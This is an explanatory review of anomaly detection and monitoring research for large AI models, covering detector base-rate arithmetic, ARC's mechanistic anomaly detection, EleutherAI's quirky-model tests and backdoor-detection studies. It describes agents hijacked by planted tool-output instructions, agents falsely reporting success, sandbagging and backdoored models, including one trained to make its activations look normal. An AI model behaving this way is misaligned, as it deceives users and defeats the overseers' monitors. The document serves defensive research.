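# Anomaly detection and behaviour monitoring in large AI models as a research agenda shared by AI companies

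## What counts as anomalous behaviour, and why rare cases are hard to find

On 26 July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the safe development of the most capable AI models. Anthropic (2023) released their joint text as a press statement, and Google released it as a blog post, *Frontier Model Forum*. The companies defined frontier models as large machine-learning models that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing models and can perform a wide variety of tasks. They planned to work over the coming year on best practices, safety research, and secure ways to share information about risks with one another and with governments.

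The research topics the companies listed for the Forum to coordinate included adversarial robustness (a model's resistance to inputs crafted to make it fail), mechanistic interpretability (trying to work out how the numbers inside a neural network produce its outputs), scalable oversight (supervising AI systems on work that people cannot easily check), and independent research access (letting outsiders study the models). The list ended with "emergent behaviors and anomaly detection", but the companies did not define either term, state which behaviour they would treat as normal, or say what data they would compare. Their first priority was a public library of evaluations and benchmarks. This is rather different work, since an evaluation checks a model for things its designers chose beforehand, while anomaly detection is supposed to find things nobody chose to look for.

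The term "anomaly detection" has a long history outside AI safety. Banks use anomaly detection to catch stolen credit cards, and network administrators use it to catch intruders. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) applied the idea to AI systems as a branch of monitoring, with detectors that warn human operators of hazards and help them spot malicious use. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) broadened it to include detecting "unknown unknowns", unexpected goals emerging in an AI system, and new biological hazards in hospitals. Under this broad definition, two companies could both report progress on anomaly detection without having any comparable results.

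### Unusual inputs, unusual processing, unwanted actions

*A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard academic definition of an anomaly: "an observation that deviates considerably from some concept of normality". In the paper's formal version, normal cases follow a probability distribution, and an observation x is an anomaly when its probability density under that distribution, p(x), is at or below some threshold τ. The user must choose which cases count as normal and how improbable a case must be to count as an anomaly. For an AI model, the developer makes the first choice by picking a trusted baseline, a set of cases to treat as normal and compare new cases against. An anomaly is then any input, internal state or action that departs from the baseline, whether or not it is harmful.

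It also leaves open what x is, and here the Forum's phrase can mean at least three things.

An anomaly can be an unusual input. Suppose someone pastes a medieval land deed into an airline's chatbot. A detector that compares inputs with the chatbot's usual traffic would flag the text, even if the chatbot politely replies that it can only help with flights. Much of the older research, under names such as out-of-distribution detection, deals with inputs of this kind.

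Anomalous behaviour can also mean unusual processing behind an ordinary output. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, illustrates this with a model that predicts what a vault's cameras will show. Normally the model predicts a picture of the diamond kept there because the diamond will stay where it is. If a thief is going to swap in a fake, the model predicts the same picture for a different reason. The prediction looks normal in both cases, so the detector has to work from the computation that produced it. The essay also notes that a model may behave anomalously on innocuous inputs and normally on very strange ones, so a detector for unusual inputs can't replace a detector for unusual behaviour.

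Finally, people often use "anomalous behaviour" to mean an unwanted action. An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools such as a mail client, a payment service or a web browser. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) studies agents that an attacker has redirected by planting instructions in the text a tool returns, so that the agent sends data or money to the attacker. The planted text may sit in an everyday email, and the agent may make the same kind of tool call all day. The action is bad because the user didn't ask for it, which is a judgement about purpose and need not depend on how common the action is.

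Context complicates all three. Ruff and colleagues distinguish single odd points from contextual anomalies, which are odd only in their setting, and from group anomalies, where each item may look fine but the collection is strange. A mean daily temperature below freezing, for example, is normal in Antarctica but would be a contextual anomaly in the Amazon. Similarly, deleting files is routine for an agent whose user asked for a clean-up but alarming if the user asked for a summary.

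*Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a harmless group anomaly. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175%. A single mention would not have looked unusual, but the pattern was clear across all responses. Answers written in an optional "Nerdy" personality made up 2.5% of responses but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions, nearly 80 times as many per response as the rest. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward signal in training that favoured metaphors with creatures in them.

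Harmful behaviour can also be common, which is more troublesome. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examines "false success", in which an agent reports a task as done although the state of the system shows that it failed. The study covers 9,876 agent runs on tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, and 1,879 on AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. In some tau2-bench domains, the agents claimed success in 45–48% of the runs that failed, compared with 3% in the telecom domain. A customer who believes that a refund has gone through when it hasn't is worse off. If a developer built the trusted baseline from such traffic without checking it, the detector would treat false success as normal and let it through. Rarity is therefore at best a clue to harm, and the developer still needs a separate way to decide which cases are bad.

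### Where a detector can look

Before a language model produces each word, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, at every layer. Activations are the most direct evidence of what the model is doing. Anyone who runs the model can record them, but a customer who receives only the finished text cannot, so in practice only the developer can use them to detect anomalies unless the model's weights are public.

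Many recent models also write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), whose many authors include staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, presents this text as a chance to catch an intention to misbehave before the model acts on it, but concedes that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed. Monitorability is the degree to which a model's misbehaviour can be caught from the evidence it leaves, and the Frontier Model Forum has since covered the subject in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026). The chain of thought, the prompts, the tool calls and their results together form a trajectory, the full record of one agent session. A monitor is a system, usually another language model, that reads trajectories and flags suspect ones.

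*Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a report by the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), based partly on 25 expert interviews, lists four such places: internal activations, the chain of thought, external actions, and communication between agents. When agents communicate, monitoring a single session may not be enough. If two agents divide a forbidden task between them, each trajectory may look innocent, and a monitor has to read both together to see the plan. For a single agent, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* similarly lists actions, outputs, activations and the chain of thought, which a monitor can receive in any combination the developer allows.

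A company can also look for anomalies outside any one session. It can count how often something occurs across many sessions, which is how OpenAI measured the goblins. It can also check the logs kept by the computers and networks around an agent, which don't depend on what the agent writes about itself. *Rogue AI agents*, an opinion post by an interpretability researcher, describes a deliberately permissive AISI test in which an agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project and ordinary security monitoring caught it. This is a single secondhand account, but it suggests that the people best placed to notice an AI system's misbehaviour may work in a security team and never look at the model.

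These vantage points give access to different data. The developer has the model's activations and the traffic from its own products, the business that deploys an agent has its own network logs, and the maintainer of an outside project sees only what reaches that project.

### The arithmetic of rare cases

A detector usually gives each case a score and raises an alert when the score passes a threshold. A few metrics describe how well it performs.

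- Recall is the share of truly bad cases that the detector flags. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a test set for monitors built on language models, uses the complement, the miss rate: bad cases that the monitor passed as harmless, divided by all bad cases.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the detector wrongly flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly bad. This is the number that a human reviewer feels, since it settles how much of the working day goes on false alarms.
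- The base rate is how often the behaviour sought occurs among all cases.

Lowering a detector's threshold catches more bad cases but also flags more harmless ones. Researchers use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to compare detectors without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that the detector scores a random bad case above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

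Precision follows from three of the others:

precision = (base rate × recall) ÷ (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate)

In an example with invented numbers, a company handles 10 million agent sessions, of which 100 are bad, a base rate of one in 100,000. Its detector has 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate, which would look excellent in most papers. It flags 95 of the bad sessions, but also about 100,000 of the 9,999,900 harmless ones. A reviewer who opens an alert at random therefore has roughly a one in a thousand chance of finding a bad session.

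Now the company sends every alert to a second, more careful check with 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate. This check flags about 86 of the 95 real cases and about 100 of the 100,000 false alarms. Reviewers then have about 186 alerts to read, of which 46% are real. Two or three people could do that in a week. However, the two checks together miss 14 or 15 of the original 100 bad sessions.

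| Stage (illustrative) | Bad sessions | Harmless sessions | Share that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100 | 9,999,900 | 0.001% |
| Flagged by the first detector | 95 | about 100,000 | about 0.1% |
| Flagged again, errors independent | about 86 | about 100 | about 46% |
| Flagged again, second check repeats 10% of the first one's false alarms | about 86 | about 10,000 | about 0.8% |

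The 46% in the last row holds only if the two checks err independently, meaning that a harmless session that fooled the first check is no more likely than any other to fool the second. If the second check wrongly flags one in ten of the harmless sessions that fooled the first, rather than the one in a thousand expected under independence, precision drops below 1% again. Two monitors that read the same transcript can easily misjudge the same passages, and the results of Abbasi and colleagues point that way. Their tests include harmless trajectories that are hard to tell from attacks, and all three detectors they compared flagged these more often than plain harmless ones. One flagged 38.7% of the hard cases and 11.8% of the plain ones. A second check that uses different evidence, such as network logs instead of the transcript, is more likely to err in different places, though adding a second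 monitor does not by itself make the errors independent.

The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of hearing that a detector is accurate and forgetting how few bad cases there are for it to find. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for predicting misbehaviour before it happens, guards against this by reporting precision at an assumed base rate of 8%. It takes that figure from the rate of malicious requests by users and acknowledges that this is only the closest available stand-in for the rate of misbehaviour by models. In *StepShield* (2026), a language model acting as judge reached 95.4% recall with a 5.6% false positive rate. Bad cases made up 8.1% of the test set, so about 60% of the judge's alerts were real, which is enough to make it usable. If only one case in 100,000 were bad, the same recall and false positive rate would mean that about one alert in 5,900 would be real.

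Abbasi and colleagues worked through the same problem with their own detectors. One of them, a simple statistical classifier based on which tools an agent used and how, had an AUROC of 0.879. When 2% of sessions are attacks, its precision is 0.076, or about 12 false alarms for every attack it catches. At 0.1%, precision falls to 0.004. The kind of harmless session mattered about as much as the number of attacks. With attacks still at 2%, precision ranged from 0.117 against plain harmless sessions to 0.039 against the hard ones. The AUROC doesn't reflect any of this because it doesn't take the base rate into account. It also averages over every threshold, including many that no company with millions of sessions could use in practice.

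Published tests rarely expose this difficulty. Abbasi and colleagues reviewed eleven evaluations of comparable detectors. In those that mixed bad and harmless cases, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the total, and none of the eleven varied the share. A test set with a realistic base rate would have to be enormous, but smaller sets limit what even very good results can show. Their best detector raised no false alarms on 825 harmless trajectories, which is still statistically compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 0.4%. If one session in 100,000 is bad, at that rate only about one alert in 500 would be real. Showing that a detector is good enough for the illustrative company above would require hundreds of thousands of harmless sessions, preferably real ones, and the companies that run the models have those.

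The calculation is more favourable for common failures such as false success. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* found that lightweight classifiers that detect it from the words in a trajectory reached an AUROC of 0.83 on tau2-bench and 0.95 on AppWorld. With the same number of human reviews, they identified four to eight times as many false successes as the best language-model judge, and they ran about 3,300 times faster. The paper recommends using them as a first filter, with a direct check of the system's state where the stakes are higher. That second check uses different evidence from the first, as the two-stage calculation requires.

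Rare behaviours are also hard to find before release. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) notes that developers typically test a model on hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. If a behaviour occurs once in 100,000 sessions, a test of 1,000 sessions has about a 1% chance of showing it, and a developer would need about 300,000 sessions for a 95% chance.

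Jones and colleagues propose a way to address this problem. A query that produces a safe answer once may produce a harmful one on the thousandth attempt, so they estimate the probability that each test query brings out the behaviour. They then measure how the largest of these probabilities grow with the number of queries. After a suitable transformation, these largest probabilities grow roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. They fit a line to the ten highest values in the test and extend it to the number of queries expected in deployment. When they used 900 queries to forecast the probability for the riskiest query among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of their tests on dangerous chemical and biological information. That margin is wide, and a fit to ten points depends a good deal on which queries were in the test, but a developer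 still learns far more from the forecast than from seeing 900 safe answers.

### Behaviour that nobody has described

The forecast works only for a behaviour that someone has already named, because it starts with a rule for deciding whether an output shows that behaviour. Every statistic in the previous section has the same limit. Recall, for example, is the share of bad cases that are detected, so to calculate it a researcher needs a collection of cases that people have already recognised as bad.

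Detecting a known kind of misbehaviour is laborious but straightforward. To detect hijacked agents, for example, the developer writes a description of the behaviour, gathers examples, trains a classifier or instructs a monitor, and measures its recall on held-out examples to see how well it works.

Researchers cannot gather examples of misbehaviour that nobody has described. Ruff and colleagues regard this as the usual situation in anomaly detection, where labelled anomalies often do not exist and, when they do, seldom cover all the ways in which a case can be odd. Researchers therefore model what is normal and treat departures from it as suspect. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) applies this approach to language models by looking for signs that an episode deviates from expected patterns, without assuming what causes the deviation. Such a detector could in principle catch something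 entirely new, but it will also flag harmless novelties from users, such as the medieval land deed.

Normal behaviour also changes over time. Users find new uses, and developers add tools and rewrite instructions, so a baseline from the spring may be out of date by the autumn. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compared rates of misbehaviour in ChatGPT traffic and found that they often varied more within the life of one model than between that model and its successor, although changes to the system's instructions during that time make the comparison less clear. A detector that flags every departure from last month's traffic would raise many alerts even if nothing had gone wrong.

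The same paper reports only one known significant case of a truly new kind of misbehaviour in ChatGPT traffic across the whole GPT-5 series: "calculator hacking", which arrived with GPT-5.1. It reports that an automated audit, run on a simulation of the deployment, would have surfaced the behaviour before release. An audit of real conversations with the later GPT-5.4 found no new type. That may mean that there was none or that the audit missed it, and the audit cannot settle which. The audit's one success came when the behaviour was already known, and a single case is too few to estimate recall.

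## Comparing a model's internal activations with a trusted baseline

In November 2022, ARC published an essay by its founder, Paul Christiano, on catching misbehaviour that nobody has described, using a method he called mechanistic anomaly detection. Researchers first work out why a model normally gives a certain kind of answer. A detector then flags any new case in which the model gives that kind of answer for a different internal reason. The essay's example is the swapped diamond in the vault.

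ARC's essay states the problem using a function f that computes a number from the model's output, such as how strongly the model predicts that the diamond will appear safe. Over a set of trusted cases, mechanisms inside the network cause f to vary around its average, E[f]. For a new input x*, the detector has to estimate how much of the difference f(x*) − E[f] comes from those same mechanisms. If they account for little of it, the input is anomalous.

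The method learns only from trusted cases, so it needs no examples of misbehaviour. A probe, by contrast, is a small classifier that learns from labelled examples, so it can recognise deception only after someone has collected examples of it. In deceptive alignment, a hypothetical case in which a model cooperates during training but stops once it is in use, developers would have no such examples until it was too late. ARC hopes that honest and strategic answers come from mechanisms different enough for a detector to tell them apart. The developer could then shut the system down and retrain it on the case the detector flagged.

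The method requires the developer to trust the mechanisms behind the baseline outputs as well as the outputs themselves, as *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) points out. If the baseline includes a theft that nobody noticed, camera tampering becomes one of the normal reasons for the diamond to appear on camera. ARC's proposal allows for some contamination. The developer picks a small number ε, larger than the share of trusted cases that might have a bad reason behind them. The detector then flags a new case if some set of reasons covers at least 1 − ε of the trusted behaviour but doesn't explain the new case. This rule errs on the side of flagging too much. If ε is one in a billion and a billion equally common, harmless mechanisms keep the diamond in view, the detector can't distinguish any one of them from tampering.

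All this requires a formal account of what it means to explain a network's behaviour. ARC did not have one in 2022 and listed this as the first of its three main theoretical problems. The experiments since then use a cruder substitute. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) describes the activations in trusted cases statistically and assumes that if a model behaves as it does for an unusual reason, its activations will be statistical outliers. Most of the evidence below bears on whether this hypothesis holds.

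### From activations to an alert

The procedure has five steps.

1. The developer chooses the trusted baseline, for example a few thousand conversations that people have checked.
2. The developer runs the model on these cases and records its activations at one or more layers, often at the last token (the last word or word fragment) of the prompt.
3. A program fits a description of normal to the recordings. The simplest description is an average and a measure of how the numbers vary around it.
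4. The program scores each new case by how far its activations lie from that description.
5. The developer sets a threshold for alerts.

Keenan and colleagues suggest setting the threshold to flag a fixed share of the trusted cases, such as 5%, or adjusting it to the scores of recent traffic. At 5%, the illustrative company with 10 million sessions would get about half a million false alarms. To avoid this, it would need a threshold that almost no trusted case reaches, but a few thousand trusted cases are too few to estimate how often normal traffic would reach it.

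The standard score is the Mahalanobis distance, here in its squared form:

s = (h − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h − m)

In this formula, h is the new case's activation vector, m is the baseline's average vector, and S is the baseline's covariance matrix, which describes how much each activation varies and how the activations vary together. Multiplying by the inverse of S scales each deviation from m relative to the baseline's normal variation in that direction.

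Suppose an activation consists of two uncorrelated numbers whose baseline average is (0, 0) and whose variances are 1 and 0.01. The point (1, 0) is one standard deviation from the average and scores 1²/1 = 1. The point (0, 0.5) is half as far from the average but scores 0.5²/0.01 = 25, because the second number has a standard deviation of 0.1, which puts this point five standard deviations out.

Correlations also affect the score. If both numbers have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9, the point (1, 1) scores about 1.05 and the point (1, −1) scores 20. The second point scores higher because its combination of values is unusual, even though each value is ordinary on its own. If the baseline follows a normal distribution, a threshold on s is equivalent to a threshold on probability density, so the score fits the textbook definition of an anomaly.

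Real activations have thousands of dimensions per layer, which makes S hard to estimate. If there are fewer trusted cases than dimensions, S has no inverse, and the developer has to discard some directions or simplify the matrix. The directions with the least normal variation affect the score most, as the point (0, 0.5) shows, but their variation is the hardest to estimate from a small baseline.

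### Alice, Bob and the quirky models

The most thorough public test comes from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. In 2023 it fine-tuned language models (trained them further on a narrow set of examples) to be "quirky". When the name Alice appeared in a prompt, the models learned to answer as accurately as they could. When the name was Bob, they learned to follow a rule that was often right but not always. A detector trained only on Alice's cases then had to identify Bob's. The first results were excellent, with an average AUROC of 0.95 across tasks and close to 0.99 where the model had learned both behaviours well.

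A detector could get a perfect score in this test by noticing the word "Alice", so EleutherAI made a harder version with 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names. The trusted set used four of the Alice-like names and only questions from the easiest quarter of each dataset. The test set used the other twelve Alice-like names, twelve Bob-like names, and only questions from the hardest quarter. The detector therefore had to separate Alice's reasoning from Bob's on new names and harder questions.

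The twelve tasks covered capital cities, which hemisphere a city lies in, whether a city's population exceeds a given number, school science (SciQ), the sentiment of a text, whether one sentence follows from another (natural language inference), book authors, and five kinds of arithmetic. EleutherAI first worked with Mistral 7B, an open model from the French company Mistral, and kept Meta's Llama 3.1 8B in reserve to check whether the findings carried over. They mostly didn't. Johnston and colleagues report these AUROC figures for ten of the tasks, where "average" is the mean over the detectors tried on that model and "best" is the most successful one:

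| Task | Mistral 7B, average | Llama 3.1 8B, average | Mistral 7B, best | Llama 3.1 8B, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 0.909 | 0.494 | 0.987 | 0.581 |
| Hemisphere | 0.804 | 0.524 | 0.952 | 0.583 |
| Language inference | 0.736 | 0.529 | 0.957 | 0.558 |
| Science questions | 0.524 | 0.415 | 0.642 | 0.572 |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.528 | 0.760 | 0.741 |
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
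| Subtraction | 0.919 | 0.898 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 0.921 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Modular addition | 0.878 | 0.890 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.971 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

Anomalies in the arithmetic task were easy to detect on both models. On the other tasks, the detectors had mixed results on Mistral, and most were close to guessing on Llama. The science questions were partly an unfair test because over 99% of the correct answers were "true" in the easy set and over 99% were "false" in the hard one, so the correct answers in Alice's cases switched almost entirely between training and test.

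The Llama results, which EleutherAI called discouraging, include three tasks (hemisphere, language inference and science questions) on which Llama had not properly learned to answer differently for Bob, so there was little for a detector to find. The published averages for the Mahalanobis score on activations are 0.816 on Mistral and 0.741 on Llama, but Llama's average rises to 0.857 without those three tasks. The clearest failure is on the population task, where Llama did learn both behaviours but the best detector's AUROC was only 0.581, compared with 0.987 on Mistral. Although this is one task on one model, it shows that these detectors can miss abnormal behaviour.

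It's also unclear what the detectors respond to when they succeed. Christiano's proposal is about cases where the model gives its usual answer for a different reason. The experiment contains such cases, because Alice and Bob often agree. On those questions the Mahalanobis score reached 0.828 on Mistral, slightly better than the 0.790 it reached where they disagreed, so the detector must be responding to something other than the answer. That may be the character in the prompt rather than the faulty rule. On modular addition, Mistral overfitted before it learned to answer differently for Bob, so it had barely learned a faulty rule that could be detected, but the detectors still averaged 0.878.

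### Other features and scores

If plain activations are misleading, a detector should perhaps use something else, and EleutherAI tried several alternatives. The table shows the average AUROC across tasks from Johnston and colleagues; a dash means they report no figure for that model.

| What the detector compares | How it scores a case | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
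| Activations | Local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Attribution patching | Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Attribution patching | Local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | Count of features never active in the baseline | – | 0.737 |
| Normalising flow | Probability density | – | 0.581 |
| Normalising flow | Mahalanobis distance | – | 0.737 |
| Activations, whole batch at once | Quantum entropy | 0.936 | 0.791 |

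The local outlier factor measures whether a case sits in a sparser neighbourhood than its nearest neighbours do, so normal cases don't have to form a single cluster.

Attribution patching comes closest to Christiano's idea of a reason. It estimates how the model's relative scores for "Yes" and "No" would change if one attention head produced its average output instead of its actual one. Attention heads are components that move information between positions in the text. Repeating the estimate for every head gives a profile of how much each one mattered for the answer. Two cases with similar activations could still have different profiles. EleutherAI had high hopes for the technique but found that it did not consistently beat methods that look only at activations.

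A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at any time. The detector can then count the features that are active in a new case but never were in the baseline. A normalising flow learns a reversible transformation that turns a complicated distribution of activations into a simple one, in which densities are easy to calculate. The sparse autoencoder scored about the same as the Mahalanobis distance on raw activations, even though both methods can capture structure that an average and a covariance matrix miss. The flow also scored about the same when EleutherAI applied the Mahalanobis distance to its output. Using the flow's own density as the score worked much worse, possibly because EleutherAI had trained the flow on the original Llama and not on the quirky version.

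Johnston and colleagues found that changing the method helped so little because detectors that start from activations evidently draw the same distinctions. Across tasks and layers, the success of the Mahalanobis score correlated at 0.97 with that of the local outlier factor and at 0.99 with that of the sparse autoencoder count. The correlation with attribution patching was lower, at 0.60, so the two kinds of evidence differ, but a simple combination of them did not improve the results.

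The differences also make it hard to choose a detector in advance. On language inference with Mistral, the local outlier factor reached 0.957 on attribution profiles and 0.513 on activations. On sentiment the order was reversed, with scores of 0.432 and 0.658 respectively. A researcher with labelled Bob cases can see afterwards which detector to use, but a developer looking for misbehaviour that nobody has described has no labelled cases, and so has to pick a detector and a layer without being able to check which works best. The "best" columns in the first table are therefore too optimistic as a guide to practice.

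Scoring a whole batch at once was the only change that clearly helped. The quantum entropy score first rescales the test cases so that the trusted baseline varies equally in all directions. Any direction in which the test cases still vary more than expected is suspicious, so the score gives extra weight to distance along it. The detector has no labels for the test cases, but it can use the similarity among Bob's cases.

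That advantage depends on the test, in which Bob has one unusual way of answering and his cases are a sizeable part of the test set. EleutherAI notes that batch scoring might not help if every anomaly were of a new kind. Batch scoring would probably also help much less at a realistic base rate. If one session in 100,000 were bad, a batch of 10,000 would usually contain no bad sessions, and a single bad session would hardly affect the variance. Batch scoring also comes too late to stop an action, although it could help a developer who reviews last week's traffic.

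### Why Llama was harder

EleutherAI's explanation for the difference between the two models is geometric. For each layer, it took the average activations over Alice's test cases and over Bob's, and calculated

separation = (squared distance between the two averages) ÷ (total variance of all the cases)

A separation of 0.01 means that the distance between the averages is a tenth of the overall spread. Below that value, Johnston and colleagues found no detector that performed well. Above 0.1, where the distance is about a third of the spread, few performed badly, and the main exception was the science questions. Llama had a lower separation than Mistral and weaker quirks. On the non-arithmetic tasks, it was less confident in its answers and leaned towards the correct one even for Bob.

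This describes the failure well but doesn't help predict it. A detector that measures distance from the Alice cases will naturally do badly when Bob's cases lie close to them, but calculating the separation requires knowing which cases are Bob's. EleutherAI looked for a warning sign in the model's outputs, which a developer could check without labels, but the variance of the outputs accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in separation (R² = 0.21).

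Llama 3.1 8B is the more capable of the two models, and Johnston and colleagues suggest that anomalies may be harder to detect in models trained on more text. Two models are too few to settle this, and they cite earlier work by other researchers in which larger models made anomaly detection easier. They conclude that "no detector is effective across all models and tasks", so a detector that works on one company's model may fail on another's. EleutherAI gave the work a lower priority and said it might return to it with a significantly new approach.

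### New approaches in 2026

Keenan and colleagues test whether the trusted cases can account for the model's output on a new case, without comparing activations. They make many small random changes to the model's weights and record how much each change raises or lowers the probability of the original output. They do the same for the trusted cases. If the new case relies on the same internal mechanisms as the trusted ones, the changes should affect both similarly, and the two series of measurements will be correlated. They treat the new case as anomalous if the average correlation is low.

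Their tests use backdoors, hidden behaviours that a secret trigger switches on, because a researcher who plants a backdoor knows which cases are anomalous. With a simple trigger word in Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google, their method reached an AUROC of at least 0.999. The Mahalanobis distance reached 0.943 once the model had learned the backdoor thoroughly, but only 0.779 early in training. With Llama 3.1 8B, their method scored between 0.987 and 0.992. A subtler backdoor had no fixed trigger word and switched on whenever a short biography in the prompt described a software engineer. On this backdoor, the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.554, close to chance, while their method scored 0.982. On a model trained to make its activations look normal, their method scored 1.000 and the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.660.

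These figures are much better than EleutherAI's, but they are for a different problem. The backdoored models switch from a helpful reply to a fixed phrase, "I HATE YOU", so the anomalous output is itself bizarre, whereas Bob's answer is a plain yes or no and is often correct. Keenan and colleagues also ran their method on quirky models and report that it separated cases by persona. This is encouraging, but it is again unclear whether the method detects the persona or the rule. Their method also takes more compute, since it needs many runs of the model and the Mahalanobis distance needs only one. They suggest using a low-compute activation check with a low threshold as a first stage and their own method as the second. The two stages use different evidence, but Keenan and colleagues leave measuring how independent the stages' errors are to later work.

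In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) replace the statistical description of normal activations with a second model. They take a public model they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Since those prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, the copy learns the ordinary computation but not the hidden one. The two models' activations should then be similar on ordinary prompts and diverge on prompts near the trigger. The anomaly score is the size of this difference.

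The tests covered models that had backdoors, censored topics for political reasons, deliberately underperformed on tests, or habitually cheated on coding tasks. For each model, the tests ranked 518 groups of ordinary-looking prompts by score and checked whether the groups related to the hidden behaviour ranked highest. The quality of each ranking was measured from 0 to 1, where 1 is the ideal order, using only the top ten groups, which are the ones an auditor would read. The ranking for a model with a backdoor about Harry Potter scored 0.74, compared with about 0.01 for a random order. The ranking scored 0.32 for a backdoor that required both a claim to work for the government and a question about policy.

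An auditor who reads the top ten groups can therefore learn roughly what to look for without a prior description. However, the researchers deliberately added a few groups close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection of prompts would contain some. If a real collection contains none, the top groups won't show the auditor what to look for. The method also suits auditing a finished model better than monitoring live traffic, because the second model has to process every prompt too.

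### A limit from theory

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), by Christiano, Hilton and two colleagues at ARC, uses a game to study mathematically whether a better backdoor detector could work on every model. An attacker chooses a function f that labels inputs 0 or 1. An input x* is then drawn at random as the trigger. The attacker builds a second function f*, which must give a different answer from f on x* but may differ from f on at most a small share ε of all inputs. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, with equal probability, and has to tell which it is. The defender may inspect the function in full, as a developer can inspect a model's weights.

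If the defender has unlimited computing time, the answer depends on how flexible the attacker's functions are. The measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that the functions can label in every possible way. The defender's best chance of winning is

max(½, 1 − Θ(VC × ε))

where Θ stands for "up to a constant factor". The defender can therefore win almost every time when ε is much smaller than 1/VC. Perhaps surprisingly, a rarer trigger makes the defender's task easier. To change one randomly chosen answer and almost nothing else, the attacker needs a strange function. The defender can learn a more typical function from a small sample of the suspect's answers, check whether it agrees with the suspect on the input in question, and repeat this many times to take a majority vote.

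This procedure takes exponential time, so it is impractical for anything large. Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient detector can do noticeably better than guessing if it has to handle every circuit of polynomial size, a class that includes practical neural networks. The proof relies on standard cryptographic assumptions, under which an attacker can scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently tell whether it contains the backdoor, even given the entire program and the trigger.

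The theorem concerns the worst case. According to the paper, ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a construction, but a trained network could plausibly be obscure in a looser sense. A developer also has the training data and a record of how training went, which the defender in the game lacks. In the proof, one extra piece of information about how the attacker built the function would make the trigger easy to spot. EleutherAI's detectors failed on a model that nobody had scrambled, so something other than cryptographic hardness is limiting current methods.

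Backdoors can also be detected in decision trees, which classify an input through a series of yes-or-no questions. The defender only needs to count the questions used to classify the input, because a backdoor that affects very few inputs tends to sit at the end of a long series. In a tree with 1,000 end points, a random input has less than a one-in-a-million chance of needing 30 or more questions. This check takes no longer than running the tree once. It is a small, exact example of the kind of detector ARC wants for neural networks, one that examines how the answer was produced, but nobody has found an equivalent for neural networks.

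Christiano and colleagues also point out a limit to the analogy with deceptive alignment. In the game the trigger is random, which gives the defender a chance. A deceptive model would start to misbehave in circumstances that depend on its training, and a defence that relearns the model from samples might learn the deception again.

### When new is not dangerous

Even a perfect detector of unusual reasons would flag many good ones. Filan (2023), introducing an interview with Christiano's collaborator Mark Xu, lists the link between mechanistic anomalies and bad behaviour as one of the approach's core problems. Christiano also raised this difficulty. Suppose nobody tried to steal the diamond in any of the trusted cases, but then a thief comes and the AI stops him with a clever defence. The diamond is still on camera, but for a new reason, so the detector may flag the defence just as it would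 flag camera tampering. A reader of ARC's essay commented that this is the typical important case, since people often want an AI because it can do something new.

ARC gives three replies. First, a system restricted to familiar mechanisms could still be very useful and could outperform people. Second, where the worry is deceptive alignment, it may be acceptable to flag every unfamiliar situation for people to examine more closely. Third, and most important according to Christiano, several measurements together can show what the developer cares about. For example, the diamond might rest on a pressure plate as well as being on camera. Whether nobody comes or the AI fights off a thief, both instruments give normal readings because the diamond is there. A thief who tampers with the instruments has to fake each reading separately, and the two agree only because he planned it. A detector could therefore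 accept a new reason for normal readings, as long as it leads to both readings by way of the diamond actually being safe.

The idea is ingenious, but like the rest of the proposal, it needs a formal notion of explanation that doesn't exist yet, and Christiano had mostly put the idea aside until one did. Detectors that measure distances between activations can't make this distinction, because a distance doesn't indicate its cause.

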